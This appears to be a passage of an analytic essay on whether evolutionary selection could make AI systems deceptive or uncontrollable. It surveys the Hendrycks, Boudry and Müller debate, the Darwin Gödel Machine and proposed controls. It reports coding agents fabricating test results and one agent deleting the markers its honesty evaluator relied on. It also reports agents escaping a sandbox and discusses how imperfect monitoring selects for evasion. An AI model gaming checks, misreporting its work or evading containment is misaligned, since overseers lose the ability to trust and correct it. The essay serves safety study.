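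Repeating the new test ten times would have cut that chance to about one in a thousand. Repeating the original test would have achieved nothing, because the organisms responded to its inputs the same way every time. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

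Mutants that copied slowly during the test and quickly afterwards left more descendants, so the test favoured them without any organism understanding that it was being tested. Ofria regained control because he could observe and delete any organism in Avida, which nobody can do with every program on the internet.

### Is competition between companies natural selection?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that similar pressures will act on commercial AI systems without anyone planning it. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, sets out his argument before criticising it. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some kinds leave more offspring than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because there are many different ones, developers base new systems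 on old ones, and the more successful ones get copied more. They could therefore become selfish, as creatures shaped by natural selection usually do. Hendrycks also expects competition to push companies and governments into giving AI agents more autonomy and adopting the most effective ones, which he thinks will tend to be "deceptive, power-seeking" and to "follow weak moral constraints".

AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary pressures* defines selfishness as furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others, so a system can be selfish in this sense without wanting anything.

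Boudry and Friederich, both philosophers, reply that dogs meet the three conditions too. People have bred many kinds of dog to be gentle and obedient, and a dog that attacks people is unlikely to have puppies. They call a population *domesticated* if people control its reproduction, and *feral* if it has escaped that control. AI systems are domesticated so far, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich add that AI development is only loosely like natural evolution, because engineers redesign systems in large steps and borrow ideas from competitors. They also point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition, because customers and regulators demanded it.

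Boudry and Friederich are right that the three conditions are not enough for Hendrycks's conclusion. The bit strings in OneMax meet all three and evolve into rows of 1s. Hendrycks therefore needs evidence that buyers will reward deception and power-seeking, or at least fail to notice them. The comparison with aviation is only of limited comfort, because a plane crash is obvious and investigators can usually find the cause. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that its workings are harder to understand. They also stress that domesticated AI can be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to kill.

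Their answer on deception is weaker. They argue that a system would hide its selfishness from the people selecting it only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Ofria's organisms behaved deceptively without any earlier motive, because doing so left them with more descendants. But those organisms copied themselves, and Ofria only removed some of them. The experiment suggests that partial control can fail, but it doesn't refute the claim that full control over copying would prevent the problem.

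### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. The paper distinguishes two scenarios. In the *breeder scenario*, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In the *ecosystem scenario*, selection arises from an open environment and people's control erodes. According to the paper, selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, as it did in Tierra.

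They also doubt that breeding would stay safe. Selecting cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but AI developers select for cognitive ability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that this will make AI systems better at deceiving people and evading control. A system also doesn't need to be cleverer than people to harm them. The rabies virus changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects, and *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper, says that evolving physical robots could do significant harm with only animal-level intelligence.

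Evolving software might also change much faster than organisms. A program can pass on what it has learned, copy useful code from unrelated programs, and use a language model to work out which changes would help it spread.

According to a statement from Szathmáry's institute, any imperfect control will select for traits that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. For example, if each self-copying program makes 20 copies before it stops, and defenders delete 99 per cent of them, each program leaves an average of 0.2 descendants and the population shrinks. But if one program in a million is harder to detect, and defenders delete only 90 per cent of its copies, it leaves an average of two descendants, so its line tends to grow.

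| Generation | Ordinary programs | Hard-to-detect programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0 | 1,048,576 |

For six generations the defenders appear to be winning. By the twentieth generation there are as many programs as at the start, and all of them are hard to detect.

The calculation doesn't support the conclusion in the institute's statement that human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". If the defenders deleted slightly more than 95 per cent of the hard-to-detect copies, each program would leave fewer than one descendant on average, and the population would die out. Smallpox likewise disappeared even though vaccination never protected everybody. But the defenders must stay above that threshold for every variant, including those they haven't seen yet.

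### An agent that rewrites its own code

Müller and colleagues see some current research as a move towards the ecosystem scenario, and one of their main examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is named after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code once it can prove that the change is an improvement. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin version tests each change instead.

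The candidates are coding agents. Each consists of a language model, which stays fixed, and a Python program that gives the model its tools and tells it how to work. Only the Python program evolves. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the first agent used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a loop that works roughly like this:

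1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Have a language model study the parent's record on a task and suggest an improvement.
3. Have the parent edit a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks. If it can still edit code, add it to the archive, and return to step 1.

The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of children)

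where the score is the fraction of tasks it solves. An agent that solves 50 per cent and already has nine children gets a weight of 0.050. One that solves 20 per cent and has no children gets 0.047, so it is almost as likely to be picked. Like MAP-Elites, this method keeps some weaker candidates in use.

After 80 rounds, performance on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it had risen from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents' changes included better editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. Runs without the archive did worse. Runs in which a fixed agent made all the changes also did worse, so the gains came partly from agents that had become better at modifying agents.

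Some agents also produced false evidence. Their records listed passed tests that had never been run. The language model had written text that looked like a testing tool's output, and later treated it as real. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues made honesty about tool use part of the score. The system marked genuine tool use with special symbols, and the evaluator counted a fabrication if the model's own text contained them. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by actually reducing fabrication. Another got the full 2 by removing the symbols, which it had been told to leave alone, so the evaluator had nothing to detect. This kind of cheating was more common when the agents could read the checking code.

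This is still a breeder scenario by Müller and colleagues' definition, because people chose the benchmarks and the copying took place in a program they could stop. The agents ran in isolated computing environments (sandboxes) with time limits. Zhang and colleagues monitored the changes and kept a record of each agent's ancestry, which let them trace how the cheating arose. Even so, their published code carries a warning that programs written by the agents may behave destructively.

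The systems that followed give people less control over the variation. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, whose agents can also edit the procedure that modifies them. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) evolves groups of agents that share experience, though it still tests them on SWE-bench and Polyglot. The coding agents in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) evolve by comparison with one another. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, measures how productive an agent's whole line of descent is.

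Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows why descendants matter so much. In his model, people decide how much computing each program's descendants receive, which is its fitness, and the programs design their own successors. If f̄(t) is the average fitness of a program's descendants after t generations, the size of its line after s generations is

Z(s) = f̄(0) × f̄(1) × … × f̄(s − 1)

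Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but designs successors with a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but designs successors with a fitness of 2. A's line has 3 programs in every later generation. B's line has 1, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, so it overtakes A's in the third generation. In the long run, selection favours whatever makes a program's descendants successful, and people who test only the current program might not measure that.

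Harris also shows that fitness need not rise, since a program may design worse successors. Fitness does reach the highest possible level if it has an upper limit and every program has some fixed chance of passing on a "locked" copy of itself. But if fitness is the sum of genuine usefulness and successful deception, both will increase. He suggests that using objective tests instead of human judgement could reduce this risk. That should help with a system that flatters its judges, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's evaluator was an objective test, and one agent got full marks by disabling it. Harris's model also leaves out programs that communicate with each other or adapt to people's behaviour.

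### How near is the danger?

Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but he thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close it is. He published his objections in a PNAS letter and a longer essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that people set the Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmarks and that none of its agents reproduced outside the experiment. Müller and colleagues had argued that reproduction is already decentralised, because anyone can copy and modify models whose parameters are public. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, only with many breeders. Dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, whose different aims made it less likely that all dogs would turn out alike.

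This fairly describes most modified models today, but a single atypical lineage can create the danger. If ten thousand breeders produce harmless models and one releases a model that copies itself, that model can multiply without further help from people.

Boudry also rejects the idea that greater intelligence brings a wish to escape. People have been improving chess programs for decades without making them harder to control. The example shows that ability can increase without a wish to escape, but a chess program gains nothing from understanding people. A model that negotiates or writes software for customers is more useful if it can predict what they will believe and notice, and the same ability would help it evade their checks.

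If some AI systems went feral, Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and defenders would have well-behaved AI systems on their side. The record of computer viruses is somewhat reassuring, but he and Friederich note that most viruses copy themselves without mutation or recombination, so defenders have little experience with software that evolves. The comparison with parasites works only as long as AI systems need people, as they do now because people build and power the computers.

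In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that governments shouldn't wait for certainty when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. They also say that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, a thousand tests have a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. With a million uses a day, the system would fail about a hundred times daily. They also cite reports from 2025 and 2026 of language models copying themselves. They accept that this copying did not result from evolution, but think it could allow evolution to begin.

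Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that excessive caution also does harm, and blames it for extra deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power. Dog breeders also tested by behaviour without knowing about genes, but they found out about a bad trait one litter at a time, whereas a company can deploy a model with a hidden fault everywhere on the same day.

Boudry also says that language models don't really deceive, because their future copies don't depend on whether anyone believes them. This may be true of a finished chatbot, but not of the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent with a higher score is more likely to have offspring, however it got the score.

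The two sides disagree more about timing than about policy, since Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues also make a larger and much more speculative claim, that AI may be a major transition in evolution comparable to the origin of multicellular life. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) praises their analysis but says that current trends are not yet evidence of such a transition, because complexity also grows in ordinary evolution.

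### From scenarios to thresholds

A regulator who wants to act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems needs some way to tell which one a given system belongs to. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties:

- the system can create copies or new instances of itself;
- prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
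- something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification;
- something selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, profits or success at evading controls;
- the system has access to an outside environment, such as the web, cloud computers or robots.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve and nearly every other evolutionary search have persistence, variation and selection. In practice, self-copying and outside access would have to separate the dangerous systems from the rest. The Darwin Gödel Machine creates new agents and runs commands, but only inside a sandbox and within a loop that people started.

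Rana and Singh would then attach conditions to release, including a ban on agents that acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, digital signatures that let a developer revoke an agent, and shutdown tests under changed conditions. These rules are sensible, but they are mostly prohibitions and procedures, not the measurable thresholds that Rana and Singh call for. A natural measure would be the average number of working copies that each copy leaves when defenders try to remove it, since a population can grow only if that number is above one.

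### What the proposed controls can do

Müller and colleagues recommend that people approve any step by which an AI system deploys or hosts itself. This is practical for release, but having to approve every candidate would stop most searches. One person could spend an hour reviewing each of the 80 rounds of a Darwin Gödel Machine run and finish in two working weeks, but spending five minutes on each of the two million programs in one FunSearch run would take about eighty years of full-time work. Requiring approval also does nothing about models whose parameters are already public.

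Some evidence supports keeping lineage records. Ofria solved his problem only when he tracked copying speeds from ancestor to descendant, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive showed which agent had removed the markers. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep such records for prompts, memories, tools, merged models and reward models. The records would help a careful developer find where a fault began and withdraw every version that inherited it, but someone who steals a model or wants it to spread won't keep them.

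Sandboxing has a mixed record. It was adequate for Tierra and, as far as anyone has reported, for the Darwin Gödel Machine. It failed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated for a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to a report the following month by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. No evolutionary search was involved, but the failure shows that a capable agent can get through barriers that would hold a simple program. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) raises a different worry, that a system might behave well in the sandbox until people decide to release it. Ofria's first organisms did something similar, though they had no intelligence.

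For the same reason, relying on selection against deception is risky. Müller and colleagues propose routine tests that penalise deception. If systems must pass these tests to survive, selection favours both honest systems and those whose deception the tests miss. Developers could make test conditions indistinguishable from ordinary use and keep measuring behaviour after the tests, based on Ofria's experience. They could also hide the checking code from the systems being tested, based on the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment. Held-out tests would help too, provided developers use them only to decide whether to stop the search.

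### Control and creativity

All these controls limit what a search can discover. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes this as a tension between control and creativity. An *open-ended* search is meant to keep producing new things indefinitely, as life on Earth has. It is valuable because it finds things nobody thought of, which is also why nobody can list in advance everything it should avoid. Rules that permit only familiar designs make the results easier to predict, but they also leave less reason to run the search.

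Some controls limit the search less than others. Rules about what a candidate may look like reduce the variety of designs. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine could change only its agents' Python code, so it could never have found a better way to train the language model those agents used. Rules about what may leave the sandbox reduce variety much less, because strange designs can still evolve inside it and people can study them before deciding whether to use them.

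This works only if a system finishes evolving before people use it. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a 2026 project in which an agent rewrites its prompts, skills and memory while it works, without starting over. If customers used an agent like that, it would change a little each day, and its developers would never have a finished product to inspect and release. They would have to either approve every change, which would remove much of the benefit, or limit what the agent can access and copy, however it changes.
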